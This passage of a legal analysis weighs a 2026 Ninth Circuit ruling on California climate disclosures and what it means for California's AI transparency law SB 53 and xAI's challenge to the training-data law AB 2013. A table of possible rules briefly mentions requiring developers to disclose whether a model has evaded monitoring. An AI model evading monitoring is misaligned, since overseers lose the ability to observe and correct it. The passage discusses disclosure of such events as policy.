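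Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court ruled against the financial-risk reporting requirement because it called for predictions about matters such as future laws and lawsuits, and for judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court called these "subjective ideological assessments". The court decided only which claims are likely to succeed, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still review the ruling.

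SB 53 has elements of both kinds of requirement. Whether a developer ran a test and what the model scored are historical facts about the developer's own operations. A judgment about whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports, especially where the danger depends on what other people do with the model. California would reply that SB 53 asks developers to summarize assessments they have done by their own methods, not to adopt the state's view of AI. That is a good argument, but the social media law also let companies use their own definitions, and it still failed in court.

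Disclosures under the AI statutes are also harder to describe as commercial speech than emissions reports are. The court accepted emissions reports partly because they help investors, comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets". SB 53 protects people who may never invest in a developer or buy its product, which makes it a better safety law than a securities rule would be but weakens that comparison. A legislature that wants more disclosure should explain how the information helps customers and investors as well as the public.

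It should also collect evidence. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them, according to WilmerHale, but nobody has comparable figures for AI safety reports. California also argued that the climate laws would prevent misleading claims. The court rejected this argument because the record didn't show that misleading claims were routine among companies that discussed climate change, Morrison Foerster reports. A finding that AI developers might mislead the public would probably not be enough. Documented cases would help, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI might supply some if its allegations prove true.

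The table applies the court's distinctions to several rules that a legislature might add.

| Possible rule | What it would make a developer say | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fines for false factual claims | Nothing | Low |
| Legal protection for developers that publish their tests | Nothing, unless they want the protection | Fairly low |
| Disclosing whether a model has evaded monitoring | A past event in its own operations | Fairly low |
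| Answering a regulator who asks what result would delay a release | Its own policy | Moderate |
| Ranking catastrophic risks and explaining how they should change its strategy | Predictions and value judgments | High |

The climate ruling unexpectedly supports the second row. The court blocked the financial-risk reports partly because California could instead have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly. By the same logic, requiring developers to meet a safety standard might raise fewer free-speech problems than requiring them to publish their opinions about safety, although disclosure is supposed to be the milder form of regulation.

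### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The next relevant decision may come in xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models.

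xAI appealed, and its opening brief reached the Ninth Circuit in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. So did the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. Its summary, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that technology companies control the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

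On 18 November, xAI asked the court to reverse the judge's decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Training-data summaries resemble the emissions reports that survived, since they describe what a company has already done. If the court still treated the summaries as noncommercial speech, SB 53's transparency reports would be in danger, because they require more judgment from developers. A ruling for xAI only on trade-secret grounds would matter much less, because SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets.
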